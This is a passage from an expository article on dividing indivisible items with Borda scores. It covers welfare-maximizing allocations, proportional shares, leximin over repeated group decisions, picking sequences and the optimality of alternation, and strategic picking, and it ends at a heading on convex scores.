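Everyone can get at least 15 points only if two of the three triples have no item in common. With eight items and three people, someone gets at most two items, and the only pair worth 15 points is x and y. The other two people must then share the six ordinary items. Neither can score more than 6 for any of these, so each needs all three items in their triple. The condition is easy to check with three people, but a puzzle with hundreds of triples becomes a division among hundreds of people.

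If the number of people is a small constant, however, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of items. Baumeister and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a problem in stages and keeps only the results that later stages need. Their program goes through the items one by one and lists every combination of scores people could have so far.

Suppose two people both rank four items in the order abcd. After the program has assigned a, the possible scores are (4, 0) and (0, 4). After b they are (7, 0), (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 7). Once it has assigned all four items, there are 16 divisions but only 11 different pairs of scores. The pair (5, 5), for example, comes from ad / bc and from bc / ad. The program needs to store only one division for each pair, because with additive utility the points that later items add do not depend on which items a person already has.

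This saves a lot of work because Borda totals are small whole numbers. Each person's total is between 0 and m(m + 1)/2, so the list has at most (m(m + 1)/2 + 1)ⁿ entries. With two people and 40 items, there are about 1.1 trillion divisions but at most 674,041 pairs of totals. With lexicographic scores, no entries would merge, because every bundle has a different total. The limit grows exponentially with the number of people, so it is of little use for large groups. With ten people and 40 items, it is more than 10²⁹.

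Nash welfare is also hard to maximize. Andreas Darmann and Joachim Schauer proved in 2015 that deciding whether a division can reach a given product is NP-complete for Borda and lexicographic scores, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. They also found that a fast method exists for k-approval scores. The list of score combinations works for Nash welfare too, since we can search it for the entry with the largest product. Baumeister and colleagues think that most practical divisions involve few enough people and items for a computer to find the best division.

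### What happens when the items or people change

A person who moves an item they already receive higher up their ranking should not lose it as a result, and all three of Baumeister and colleagues' rules meet this condition. But the person may lose a different item. Suppose Ann ranks four items abcd and Ben ranks them dabc. The division with the highest sum of scores gives a, b and c to Ann and d to Ben. If Ann moves b and c above a, she still gets b and c, but Ben gets a because it is now her third choice and his second.

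Adding items can also leave someone worse off. In the five-item example, Ben gets b, c, d and e under the sum. Suppose two more items, f and g, are added. Ann now ranks the items abcdefg, Ben bcdfgea and Cara fgabcde. Nobody has changed their order for the original five. The table shows the new scores.

| Item | Ann | Ben | Cara | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 1 | 5 | Ann |
| b | 6 | 7 | 4 | Ben |
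| c | 5 | 6 | 3 | Ben |
| d | 4 | 5 | 2 | Ben |
| e | 3 | 2 | 1 | Ann |
| f | 2 | 4 | 7 | Cara |
| g | 1 | 3 | 6 | Cara |

Ben has lost e and gained nothing, so he is worse off by any utility function that gives e a positive value. Before the new items were added, he scored e at 2 and Ann scored it at 1. Ann ranks the new items below e, which raises her score for e to 3, but Ben ranks them above e, so his score stays at 2. Adding candidates can change the winner of a Borda election in the same way.

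The same mechanism operates when people leave. In another of Baumeister and colleagues' examples, three people divide nine items, and the division with the highest sum gives items g and h to Ben. If Cara leaves with her bundle, and Ann and Ben apply the rule again to the remaining items, g and h go to Ann. Two of the items that Cara took were above g and h in Ann's ranking but below them in Ben's, so Ann's scores for g and h rise relative to his.

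The table lists their results for Borda scores. Some of these results require suitable tie-breaking. A person is "certainly worse off" if they are worse off under every additive utility that fits their ranking.

| Property | Sum | Minimum | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who moves one of their items up their ranking keeps that item | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They also keep the rest of their bundle | No | No | No |
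| If some people leave with their bundles, the others' division stays the same | No | No | No |
| Extra items make nobody certainly worse off | Only with two people | No | No |
| A person and a newcomer with the same ranking together do at least as well as that person did alone | Yes | Open | Open |

Baumeister and colleagues conjecture that no rule in the family keeps the division among the remaining people the same when others leave, except perhaps under special conditions. Such failures may hardly matter in a one-time divorce settlement, but they are more troubling for an estate where items keep turning up, because an heir could have a reason to hide one.

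### When everyone can get a proportional share

People may also want a guaranteed share. A division is proportional if each of the n people receives at least 1/n of the value they attach to all the items together. This is impossible with one item and two people. Darmann and Klamler asked when it is possible with Borda scores, assuming that everyone gets the same number of items. Their scores start at 0, while the examples here start at 1, but the results are the same when bundles are of equal size.

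| Items per person | Number of people | What everyone can get |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Any | A proportional share |
| Odd, at least 3 | Odd | A proportional share |
| Odd, at least 3 | Even | At worst, half a point less than a proportional share |

The proofs of these guarantees have people pick items in a carefully chosen order. A person who picks at turn t gets their t-th choice or better, because only t − 1 items have been taken. Identical rankings are therefore the worst case, and an order that gives everyone a proportional share in that case also does so for any other rankings, as long as people pick honestly.

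With two people and four items, the picking order 1221 works. If the rankings are identical, person 1 gets 4 + 1 = 5 points and person 2 gets 3 + 2 = 5, which is half of the total of 10. When each person gets an even number of items, alternating between an order such as 12 and its reverse always balances these scores. Three people with three items each need a less regular order, such as 123312231.

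| Person | Turns | Points if rankings are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st, 5th, 9th | 9 + 5 + 1 = 15 |
| 2 | 2nd, 6th, 7th | 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 |
| 3 | 3rd, 4th, 8th | 7 + 6 + 2 = 15 |

When an even number of people each receive an odd number of items, they cannot always all get at least an equal share of the points. For example, if two people rank six items identically, the points add up to 21, so the most even split gives one person 11 and the other 10.

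Two people with different rankings of an even number of items can always divide them so that each gets at least half of the total value by their own scores, except in some cases with six items. If one person ranks six items abcdef, a proportional division is impossible for only four of the other's 720 possible rankings: abcdef, abcedf, acbdef and acbedf.

A small disagreement between two people's rankings is sometimes not enough to let both get 11 points. If one person ranks the items abcdef and the other ranks them abcedf, they can reach a total of 22 points by giving d to the first person and e to the second, so that each of these items is worth 3 points to its owner. To get 11 points each, both people would need another 8 points from a, b, c and f, which are worth 6, 5, 4 and 1, and no combination of these makes 8.

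Darmann and Klamler also show that small differences between rankings can be enough to make proportional shares possible when the number of people is even and at least four. In their example, half the people have identical rankings, and each of the others swaps a different pair of neighboring items in that ranking. They conclude that proportional shares are almost certain to be possible when people's preferences differ realistically.

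However, the guarantee applies only to the points. In the 1221 division, person 2 gets b and c, which carry exactly half of the points. If a is worth more to person 2 than the other three items together, b and c are worth less than half of the total value to person 2. A proportional share of Borda points is a proportional share of value only if the steps in value from one item to the next are roughly equal.

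### Sharing decisions over time

Sometimes a group divides influence over a series of decisions instead of items. In an example from *The Leximin Approach for a Sequence of Collective Decisions* (Kahana and Hazon, 2023), friends studying for an exam choose a restaurant every day. Most want pizza, but Bob wants sushi, and it seems unfair if he never gets it. In each of T rounds, a group of n people picks one of m candidates for everybody. Each person's Borda scores run from m − 1 to 0 in every round, and their scores for the winners add up over the rounds. Someone who could decide alone would get T(m − 1) points, so a proportional share is T(m − 1)/n.

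Kahana and Hazon compared three methods. In round-robin, people take turns choosing. The second method maximizes Nash welfare, and the third maximizes leximin. A single decision among six restaurants shows how they differ.

| Restaurant | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

A proportional share is 2.5 points, and only c gives both people at least that much. Leximin chooses c. Nash welfare chooses a, since 5 × 2 is more than 3 × 3. Round-robin chooses a or f, depending on whose turn it is.

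If utilities can take any values and the group doesn't know what future choices it will face, no method can guarantee proportional shares. Two weaker guarantees are also impossible. One is that each person would have a proportional share if they could change the result of a single round to their favorite. The other is that each person gets at least what they could count on if people took turns choosing and they always went last. These guarantees fail because a group may use up its chances to please one member on decisions that hardly matter to him, just before one that matters a great deal.

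Borda scores remove this difficulty because they make every round equally important to everyone. Kahana and Hazon prove that in any round with m candidates, a group can promise its members any whole numbers of points that add up to m − 1, and some candidate will give everyone at least the points they were promised. Suppose each person vetoes every candidate that would give them less than their promise. Someone promised x points vetoes exactly x candidates, those they score from 0 to x − 1. The group therefore vetoes at most m − 1 candidates, and at least one remains. With five friends and six restaurants, each friend can veto their last choice, or Bob alone can veto everything except sushi.

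The group can ensure that everyone ends up less than one point short of a proportional share by distributing these promises evenly over the rounds. Leximin achieves this even when the group must decide each round without knowing the later ones. No method can guarantee a smaller gap. If n people choose once among n candidates and each has a different last choice, whichever candidate wins gives somebody 0 points. That person's proportional share is (n − 1)/n, so the gap is almost 1 point in a large group.

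The other two methods have much weaker guarantees. Round-robin can leave someone almost m − 1 points short, for example if everyone else always chose that person's least favorite restaurant and the rounds end just before that person's turn. Maximizing Nash welfare can leave someone at least (m − 3)/2 points short, which is 9 points with 21 candidates.

When the group knows all the rounds in advance, leximin with Borda scores also provides both of the weaker guarantees, and its result is efficient. Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah asked in 2017 whether any method can always combine these three properties, and this partly answers their question. When the group decides round by round, leximin keeps the two guarantees but is not always efficient. It is easy to compute in this case, because the group only has to compare m candidates in each round.

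These results fit daily lunches better than a city council's monthly choice of which activity to subsidize, another of Kahana and Hazon's examples. A parent may care a lot about one month's decision and little about the next, but Borda scores give both months the same range. If all the rounds are about equally important, more of them may help, because Kahana and Hazon conjecture that for any numbers of people and candidates, leximin with Borda scores gives everyone a full proportional share once there are enough rounds.

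## Taking turns, the best-known theorem for Borda utilities

Finding the division with the highest Borda total requires a full ranking from everyone. A picking sequence doesn't require rankings. People choose one item at a time in a fixed order, as children do when they take turns choosing players for two teams. With two people and four items, for example, the order 1221 guarantees each person a proportional share of the Borda points.

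In *A General Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2011), Bouveret and Lang asked which sequence of turns an authority should choose if it knows nothing about people's preferences. The answer depends on how utility relates to rank, how similar people's rankings are, and how the authority combines people's utilities. One of their cases uses additive Borda scores, fully independent rankings, and utilitarian welfare. Everyone picks sincerely, always taking their favorite remaining item.

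Bouveret and Lang computed the best sequences for two people and up to 12 items, and strict alternation (121212...) always had the highest expected total. They conjectured that this holds for any number of items, and Kalinowski and colleagues proved it in 2013. Kalinowski and colleagues based their proof on a fast method they found for calculating a sequence's expected welfare. Bouveret and Lang had conjectured that this calculation is NP-hard, which seemed plausible because 12 items allow about 479 million rankings per person.

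### Adding one turn at a time

Suppose person 1 has the first turn and there are m items. After that turn, the same sequence without its first turn decides who gets the other m − 1 items. Call this the smaller game, with Borda scores from m − 1 down to 1. The expected utilities in the two games are related as follows:

- Person 1's expected utility is m plus person 1's expected utility in the smaller game.
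- Every other person's expected utility is (m + 1)/m times that person's expected utility in the smaller game.

The first rule holds because person 1 takes the item they value at m and values the remaining items at m − 1 down to 1, as in the smaller game.

For the second rule, look at the first turn from person 2's point of view. The rankings are independent, so person 1's favorite is equally likely to be in any place in person 2's ranking. Take the item that person 2 ranks q-th from the bottom among those that remain, which scores q in the smaller game. If person 1 took something that person 2 ranks below it, the item's real score is q + 1. This has a probability of q/m, because q of the m places in the full ranking are low enough. Otherwise its real score is q. On average, the item is worth

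q + q/m = q × (m + 1)/m.

The factor (m + 1)/m is the same for every item, so it applies to the whole expected utility, and we don't need to know how likely person 2 is to get each item.

This cancellation depends on the equal steps between scores. With four items and lexicographic scores of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the scores in the smaller game are 4, 2 and 1. On average, the bottom item in the smaller game is worth 1.25 in the full game, or 1.25 times its smaller-game score, and the top item is worth 7, or 1.75 times its score. Because these factors differ, person 2's expected utility depends on which items person 2 is likely to get. Kalinowski and colleagues handle such cases by also tracking the probability that a person gets the item in each place of their ranking. This takes about m times as much computation but is still fast.

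Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the choice of sequence either. Each person gains the constant once per item received, so the total rises by the same amount under every sequence. The theorem therefore covers all linear score functions.

### Six items, worked through

We can use the two rules to calculate the expected utilities for any sequence, starting from the last turn. The table compares alternation with a sequence in which person 1 picks three items before person 2 picks any.

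| Items left | Turns left | Person 1 | Person 2 | Turns left | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 212 | 2.67 | 4.5 | 222 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1212 | 6.67 | 5.63 | 1222 | 4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 21212 | 8 | 10.63 | 11222 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 121212 | 14 | 12.40 | 111222 | 15 | 10.5 |

In the last row for alternation, person 1 gets 6 + 8 = 14, and person 2 gets 10.63 × 7/6 = 12.40. The expected total is 26.4, compared with 25.5 for 111222, because person 1 gets one point less and person 2 gets nearly two more.

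The values of the turns show why sharing them helps. Person 1's first pick is worth 6 points, and a second pick right after it would be worth 5. Person 2's favorite is still available five times out of six, so the second turn is worth 5.83 to person 2. The third turn is worth 4.8 to person 1 and 4.67 to person 2, so giving it to person 1 is slightly better. These figures suggest that the order within a round matters little, but they don't prove the theorem, because each turn also affects the value of later turns.

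The full calculation confirms this. The sequence 121221 gives the two people 13.2 and 13.1 points, for a total of 26.3. That total is almost as high as alternation's, and the split is much more equal. *Strategic Behavior in a Decentralized Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods*, by Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues, reports a brute-force search which found that this sequence gives the worse-off person the highest expected utility.

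The same search applies when a soccer coach selects two captains and lets them divide eight other players. To make the weaker team as strong as possible on average, the first captain should have the first, third, sixth and eighth picks (12122121). The captains then expect 22.6 and 23.2 points, compared with 24 and 21.8 under alternation. The calculation assumes that their rankings are unrelated, but captains usually agree on who the good players are. If their rankings are identical, every player is worth the same to both, so the sequence affects only how the total is split between the teams.

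### Why the proof is hard

We can build every sequence by adding turns to the front of a shorter one, so induction is a natural approach, in which the theorem for ten items would imply it for eleven. For any sequence, let x be the first picker's expected utility minus their expected utility under alternation, and let y be the same difference for the other person. The theorem is that x + y is never positive.

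Suppose a sequence of ten turns has x = −12 and y = 11.9. Their sum is −0.1, which is consistent with the theorem. Now suppose we add a turn at the front for the person who already goes first. Under alternation the other person would get that turn, so we compare each person with the opposite role in the ten-item game. In that game, the first picker's expected utility is about 2.76 points higher than the second picker's. The new x is −12 + 2.76 = −9.24, and the new y is (11.9 − 2.76) × 12/11 = 9.97. Their sum is 0.73, so the longer sequence would beat alternation.

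No real sequence has these values, but the theorem for ten items does not rule them out. The difficulty is that each extra turn for one person multiplies the other person's expected utility by more than 1, so a large advantage for the other person can outgrow a slightly larger disadvantage for the first.

Kalinowski and colleagues avoided this by proving a stronger statement at each step of the induction. For any sequence S, they prove that neither S nor any sequence made by putting a run of one person's turns in front of it, such as 1S, 11S and 111S, or 2S, 22S and 222S, beats alternation of the same length. The theorem as a whole is no stronger, since it already covers the longer sequences, but each step of the induction can assume more.

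Suppose the statement is true for S, which starts with person 1, and we want to prove it for 2S. The statement for S already covers 22S, 222S and so on, so the new cases are 12S, 112S and so on. These could beat alternation only if person 2 had a large advantage over alternation in S. But then person 2 would also have a large advantage in 1S, 11S and so on, and we already know that those sequences don't beat alternation. Person 1's disadvantage in S must therefore be large enough to keep the new sequences below alternation as well. The argument for 1S is similar.

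The proof covers only two people, because the exact formulas become much harder to work with for larger groups.

### How much alternation gives up

The recursion gives exact formulas for two people who alternate. If m is even, person 1 expects m(m + 1)/3 points and person 2 expects (m² − 1 + γ)/3, where γ is the product 3/2 × 5/4 × 7/6 × ... with m/2 factors. For large m, γ is about √(2m/π). With 40 items, they expect 546.7 and 534.7 points, so the person who goes first expects 12 points more, or about 2%.

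Kalinowski and colleagues compare alternation with two other methods. One maximizes the Borda total by giving each item to whoever ranks it highest. The other assigns each item by coin toss, regardless of preferences.

| Method | Expected total, two people | Expected total, n people and many items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | m(m + 1)/2 | m(m + 1)/2 |
| Alternation | ((2m − 1)(m + 1) + γ)/3 | about nm²/(n + 1) |
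| Each item to whoever ranks it highest | (m + 1)(4m − 1)/6 | about nm²/(n + 1) + m/2 |

For two people, these formulas give:

| Items | Random | Alternation | Each item to whoever ranks it highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| 12 | 78 | 100.6 | 101.8 |
| 40 | 820 | 1,081.4 | 1,086.5 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6,702.3 | 6,716.5 |

With m items, the expected loss from alternating instead of collecting rankings is less than m/6 points. The total grows with m², so the loss becomes a negligible share of it as m rises. A large loss is also unlikely in any single division. With 100 items, alternation has at least a 95% chance of reaching 93% of the highest possible total.

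The highest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1) on average. With many items, an item's scores from n people behave like n such draws multiplied by m, so the item is worth about nm/(n + 1) to whoever ranks it highest. Random allocation gets only m/2 per item on average, so it reaches 75% of the best total with two people, 55% with ten, and close to 50% in very large groups.

When there are many items and everyone has one turn per round, each person expects about m²/(n + 1) points, whatever the order within each round. Any such sequence therefore comes close to the best total. Bouveret and Lang had already claimed this, but Kalinowski and colleagues found that the earlier proof was wrong. It implied that each person gets about m²/n, for a total of m², which is more than the best division achieves on average.

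### When alternation does badly

The theorem is about averages over all profiles, and another sequence can beat alternation in a particular profile. Suppose person 1 ranks six items abcdef and person 2 ranks them afbcde.

| Sequence | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121212 | a, b, d (6 + 5 + 3 = 14) | f, c, e (5 + 3 + 1 = 9) | 23 |
| 121111 | a, b, c, d, e (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 20) | f (5) | 25 |

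Person 2 ranks f higher than person 1 does, which moves b, c, d and e down one place in person 2's ranking, so each is worth one point more to person 1 than to person 2. Giving all four to person 1 produces the highest possible total, but person 2 loses four points. An authority can choose 121111 for this reason only if it already knows the rankings.

Baumeister and colleagues measured how bad such cases can get. They divide the highest possible Borda welfare by the welfare from a picking sequence, and take the largest value of this ratio over all profiles. They call it the price of elicitation-freeness, because it is what an authority may lose by not asking for rankings. For two people alternating over an even number of items, they proved that the price for total welfare is between

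1 + (m − 2)/(m(m + 2)) and 3/2 + 3/(2m + 2).

With six items, the limits are 1.08 and 1.71. The profile above has a ratio of 25/23, about 1.09. For n people and many items, the upper limit approaches 2 − 1/n, so the best total is never much more than twice what alternation gives. The upper limit holds because whoever has turn t gets at least their t-th choice, and an item still available after i full rounds can't be among anyone's top i choices.

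For egalitarian welfare, the price with two people is at most 3/2 + 1/m. The proof compares alternation's worst result, which occurs when rankings are identical, with a division in which everyone gets all their favorites. No profile produces both results, so the true price is below this bound.

Baumeister and colleagues also tested two million random profiles for each number of items. The worst ratio they found for total welfare approached 1 as the number of items grew. But random sampling rarely finds the most damaging profiles. Suppose person 1 ranks 40 items from 1 to 40, and person 2 has the same ranking except that items 31 to 40 come first. Person 1 takes items 1 to 10 while person 2 takes 31 to 40. They then alternate over the other 20 items, each of which is worth ten points more to person 1. Person 2 gets ten of these, which lowers total welfare by 100 points. Total welfare is 1,020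 points under alternation and 1,120 under the best division, a ratio of 1.10. The ratio stays at about 1.1 for any larger number of items if the blocks keep the same proportions, so the worst-case ratio doesn't approach 1.

### Choosing the order for known preferences

Even when an authority knows people's utilities and could hand out the best division, people may accept a picking sequence more readily, because they can check that the order is fair and that everyone followed it. In *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods*, Aziz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2015) studied what such an authority can achieve by choosing the order, assuming that people pick sincerely. They asked whether a given level of welfare is possible (some allowed order reaches it) and whether it is necessary (every allowed order does).

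In the table, "hard" means NP-complete or coNP-complete. coNP-complete problems are the counterpart of NP-complete ones for questions about every case.

| Question | Any order | Everyone gets the same number of items | Everyone has one turn per round | Each round reverses the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can some order reach a given total? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Does every order reach a given total? | Open | Hard | Hard | Hard |
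| Can some order give everyone at least a given utility? | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Does every order give everyone at least that much? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

If any order is allowed, the highest total is easy to reach. The authority sorts the items by the highest utility anyone gets from them and gives each turn to the person with that utility. The fourth question is also easy in this case. Some orders leave a person out entirely, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

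These results are for people whose utilities can take any values. Borda scores are a special case, so problems that are easy in general are also easy for Borda scores, but hard ones may become easy. Aziz and colleagues note that the third question with any order remains hard with Borda scores.

Harvard Business School has used a version of the method in the last column to assign places on courses. It put the students in a random order and reversed that order every round. Aziz and colleagues conclude that it is NP-hard to calculate the probability that this method reaches a given level of welfare.

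Sincere picking can also produce a division that everyone would like to change. Suppose two people both rank four items abcd, and the sequence is 1221. The items are worth 5, 4, 2 and 0 to person 1, and 8, 2, 1 and 0 to person 2. Person 1 gets a and d, worth 5, and person 2 gets b and c, worth 3. If they exchanged bundles, person 1 would have 6 and person 2 would have 8. Their Borda scores would not change, because each bundle is worth 5 Borda points to both people. Steven Brams and Daniel King showed that sincere picking always gives a division that no exchange can improve for everyone, judging only by people's rankings of the items.

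### When people pick strategically

People who know each other's rankings can often do better by not picking sincerely. Suppose person 1 ranks four items abcd, person 2 ranks them bcda, and they pick in the order 1221. With sincere picking, person 1 gets a and d, and person 2 gets b and c. But person 2 likes a least and will leave it until the end, so person 1 can take b first and still get a on the last turn. Person 2 then gets c and d.

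If both people reason this way, we can look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each person makes the best choice at every turn, expecting the other to do the same afterward. Working backward from the last turn would find it, but the number of possible games grows too quickly. Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *Strategic Behavior when Allocating Indivisible Goods Sequentially* that a shortcut works for two people taking turns in any order. David Kohler and R. Chandrasekaran had found it in 1971 for two people who alternate.

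The shortcut reverses the sequence and both rankings, swaps the rankings between the two people, and lets them pick sincerely. In the example, the reversed sequence is again 1221. Person 1 picks by person 2's reversed ranking, adcb, and person 2 by person 1's reversed ranking, dcba. Person 1 takes a, person 2 takes d and c, and person 1 takes b. The strategic game gives the same division. The method works because whoever has the last turn can safely leave the item the other person likes least until the end.

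With Borda scores, strategic picking doesn't change a sequence's expected total if the sequence reads the same backward, apart from exchanging the two people's names. Alternation does, since 1212 becomes 2121. The reason is that reversing a ranking turns a score of s into m + 1 − s. Suppose person 1 ends up with j items in the strategic game. Their total score is j(m + 1) minus their total score in person 1's reversed ranking. All m items together score m(m + 1)/2 in any ranking, so person 1's utility is

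j(m + 1) − m(m + 1)/2 + (the score of person 2's items in person 1's reversed ranking).

The last term is person 2's utility in the reversed game. The same formula applies to person 2, with m − j items. When we add the two utilities, the other terms cancel, so total welfare is the same in the strategic game as in the reversed game with sincere picking. In the example, both totals are 12.

Every profile is the reverse of exactly one profile, and all profiles are equally likely, so the expected total under strategic picking equals the expected total of the reversed sequence under sincere picking. No sequence has a higher expected total under sincere picking than alternation, so alternation is still optimal under strategic picking. Strategic picking raises the total in some profiles and lowers it in others, but these changes cancel exactly. In the brute-force calculations by Kalinowski and colleagues,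 the expected utility of the worse-off person rose by less than 1%.

The result is different if only one person is strategic and the other picks sincerely. In Bouveret and Lang's *Manipulating picking sequences*, the strategic person goes through their own ranking from the top and adds each item to a wish list if they can still get the whole list. The strategic person then picks the listed items in the order the other person would take them. With two people, this gives the strategic person the best bundle for any additive utilities that fit their ranking, as long as no two items tie.

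Bouveret and Lang put the resulting loss of total Borda welfare under alternation at no more than about 33%, but a simple count gives a tighter bound. Even if the strategic person goes first, the sincere person's i-th pick drops by at most i places, so the total loss is at most m(m + 2)/8 points. Sincere alternation always produces at least m(m + 1)/2 points, so the loss can't be much more than a quarter.

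Kalinowski and colleagues also extended a remedy that Steven Brams and Todd Kaplan had proposed for alternation. When someone picks an item, they can offer to exchange it for one that the other person already has. The other person accepts or rejects the offers at the end, starting with the most recent. In the first example, if person 1 takes b, person 2 can take a and offer to exchange it for b. Person 1 prefers a and will accept, so the strategic move gains nothing. With two people and this rule, the equilibrium division is the one that sincere picking would give, for any sequence.

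With three people, there may be several equilibria. Suppose persons 1 and 3 rank four items abcd, person 2 ranks them cdab, and the sequence is 1231. Person 1 can take a first and end up with a and d, or take c first and end up with b and c. Both bundles are worth 5 Borda points, so either choice leads to an equilibrium. Convex scores can make person 1 prefer the first bundle, and concave scores the second. Kalinowski and colleagues combined copies of this example to show that the number of equilibria can double with every four extra items. When the number of people is unlimited, finding even one equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem.

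Another kind of equilibrium avoids these difficulties. Everyone commits to a ranking in advance and then picks by it. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their ranking while the others keep theirs. *Equilibria in Sequential Allocation* (Aziz, Goldberg and Walsh, 2017) gives a fast method for finding one such equilibrium, called the bluff profile. It leads to the same division as sincere picking, whatever utilities fit the rankings. But people may not find it by trial and error, because even with two people, a series of changes that each benefit the person making them can lead back to where it started.

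## What carries over to other score functions

The theorem on alternation assumes Borda scores. Nobody's utilities match these exactly, so it matters how far the scores can change before another sequence does better. The scores can change by any amount as long as the steps between consecutive scores stay equal.

### Scores with equal steps

Suppose everyone has the same linear score function g(k) = αk + β, with α negative. The Borda score for place k is m + 1 − k, so we can write

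g(k) = |α| × (Borda score) + c, where c = β + α(m + 1).

The factor |α| multiplies every total by |α|, and the constant c adds mc to every total if the procedure hands out all m items. Neither change affects which division or sequence has the higher total, so alternation remains the best sequence for two people. With six items and scores from 106 down to 101, alternation has an expected total of 626.4 and 111222 has 625.5, each 600 more than with Borda scores. Kalinowski and colleagues note that their theorem therefore covers quasi-indifferent scores.

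The same is true of elections. If places are worth 25, 15 and 5 points instead of 2, 1 and 0, the totals in the five-voter election are 85 for a, 95 for b and 45 for c. Each total is ten times the old one plus 25, so b still wins.

The conclusion still holds when people pick strategically. A given sequence fixes how many items each person gets, so the constant adds the same amount to every bundle that person could end up with, and their best moves stay the same. But the argument requires every item to be assigned. If a procedure can leave items unassigned, a larger constant favors divisions that assign more items.

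### When the constant or the scale matters

Adding a constant to every score does matter if we judge a division by its worst-off person. Suppose two people both rank five items abcde. With scores from 5 down to 1, the best division gives one person a and c, worth 8, and the other b, d and e, worth 7. If we add 10 to every score, whoever gets two items is worse off, so the best division gives that person a and b, worth 29, and the other c, d and e, worth 36. The best division changes as soon as the constant exceeds 2, and so does the division with the highest product of utilities. If everyone must get the same number of items, the constant raises all utilities equally, so the division that is best for the worst-off person stays the same.

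Ratios also depend on the constant added to every score. In the six-item profile where alternation gets 23 points and the best division gets 25, the scores run from 6 to 1 and the ratio is 1.09. The ratio is 1.12 if the scores run from 5 to 0 and 1.02 if they run from 16 to 11, although the gap is still two points. Worst-case limits on the ratio, such as the result that the best Borda total is at most about twice what alternation gives, therefore apply only to scores that run from m down to 1.

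A change of scale is harmless only if it is the same for everyone. Suppose person 2's steps are twice as large as person 1's, so that person 2 values six items at 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The expected total is 40.4 under alternation with person 2 going first, but 43.7 under 222212. The second total is higher because person 2, whose scores are larger, gets five of the six items. In an election, a voter with doubled steps likewise counts as two voters.

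Constants that differ between people don't affect an election, since each voter's constant is added to every candidate's score. They can matter in division, because a person collects their constant once per item. An authority that can't tell whose scores are steeper or higher can still rely on alternation if it expects the same slope and constant from each person on average, and these are unrelated to the rankings. The expected total is then still a linear function of the expected Borda total.

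### Unequal steps when the rankings are known

An authority that knows everyone's rankings gets the highest total score by giving each item to whoever ranks it highest. This holds for any strictly decreasing score function that everyone shares, even if the steps between scores are unequal. Borda and lexicographic scores therefore lead to the same division, apart from ties.

Other comparisons between divisions can change completely when the score function changes. *Sequential Allocation Rules are Separable* (Kuckuck and Rothe, 2018) gives an example in which three people rank nine items as abcdefghi, bafigdche and dabfeihcg.

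| Division | Borda scores | Lexicographic scores |
|---|---|---|
| bhi / acf / deg | 11, 18, 15 | 131, 196, 273 |
| ce / dfgi / abh | 12, 22, 18 | 80, 120, 196 |

All three people are better off with the second division under Borda scores, but with the first under lexicographic scores. Weighing one person against another cannot settle which division is better, because the three people agree under each score function, and which division they prefer depends on the function.

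Quasi-indifferent scores from 1.09 down to 1.01 are linear, so the second division has the higher sum, 9.52 against 9.44. But its worst-off person has only two items, worth 2.12 points, while the worst-off person in the first division has 3.11 points.

### Three items without knowing the rankings

An authority that doesn't know the rankings has to choose a sequence by its expected total, so the sizes of the steps between scores matter. With two people, three items and full independence, we can calculate the expected total for any scores.

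Under 121, person 1 takes their favorite. Person 2 gets their favorite two times out of three and their second choice otherwise. The item left for person 1 is equally likely to be their second or third choice. Adding these up gives the first row of the table, and the other rows follow the same way.

| Sequence | Expected total | Borda (3, 2, 1) | Lexicographic (4, 2, 1) | 2-approval (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
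| 121 | (10g(1) + 5g(2) + 3g(3))/6 | 7.17 | 8.83 | 2.5 |
| 122 | (10g(1) + 4g(2) + 4g(3))/6 | 7 | 8.67 | 2.33 |
| 112 | (8g(1) + 8g(2) + 2g(3))/6 | 7 | 8.33 | 2.67 |

Alternation wins with Borda and lexicographic scores but loses to 112 under 2-approval. Under 112, person 1 is certain to get two approved items, and person 2 approves of the remaining item two times out of three, for an expected total of 8/3. Under alternation, person 2 is certain to get an approved item, but person 1 approves of their second item only half the time, so the expected total is 5/2.

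Alternation is never worse than 122. Its lead over 112 is

(2 × [g(1) − g(2)] − [g(2) − g(3)])/6,

so it is the best sequence whenever the step from first to second place is at least half as large as the step from second to third. Borda scores are well within this limit, and so are mildly concave scores such as 5, 3 and 0. With three items, then, small errors in the guess that steps are equal don't matter.

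### Borda scores as a sum of approval scores

We can build every other score function from approval scores, so the 2-approval example is not the exception it appears to be. With four items, a favorite earns 4 Borda points because it is in the person's top one, top two, top three and top four, and a last choice earns 1 because it is only in the top four. The Borda total of a division is therefore the number of items that go to someone who ranks them first, plus the number that go to someone who ranks them in their top two, and so on.

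The table gives the expected numbers for two people and four items. Every item is in its owner's top four, which adds 4 to each Borda total.

| Sequence | In owner's top one | In owner's top two | In owner's top three | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1212 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 3.63 | 12.29 |
| 1221 | 1.75 | 2.83 | 3.67 | 12.25 |
| 1122 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 1112 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 11.5 |

Alternation ties for giving people the most favorites, but 1122 gives them the most items from their top two, and 1112 gives them the most from their top three. Alternation has the highest Borda total because it does fairly well on all three counts, which Borda scores weight equally. Other score functions weight the three counts by how much the score drops after first, second and third place. If nearly all of the drop comes after second place, 1122 has the highest total, and if nearly all of it comes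 after third, 1112 does.

### The conjecture for convex scores

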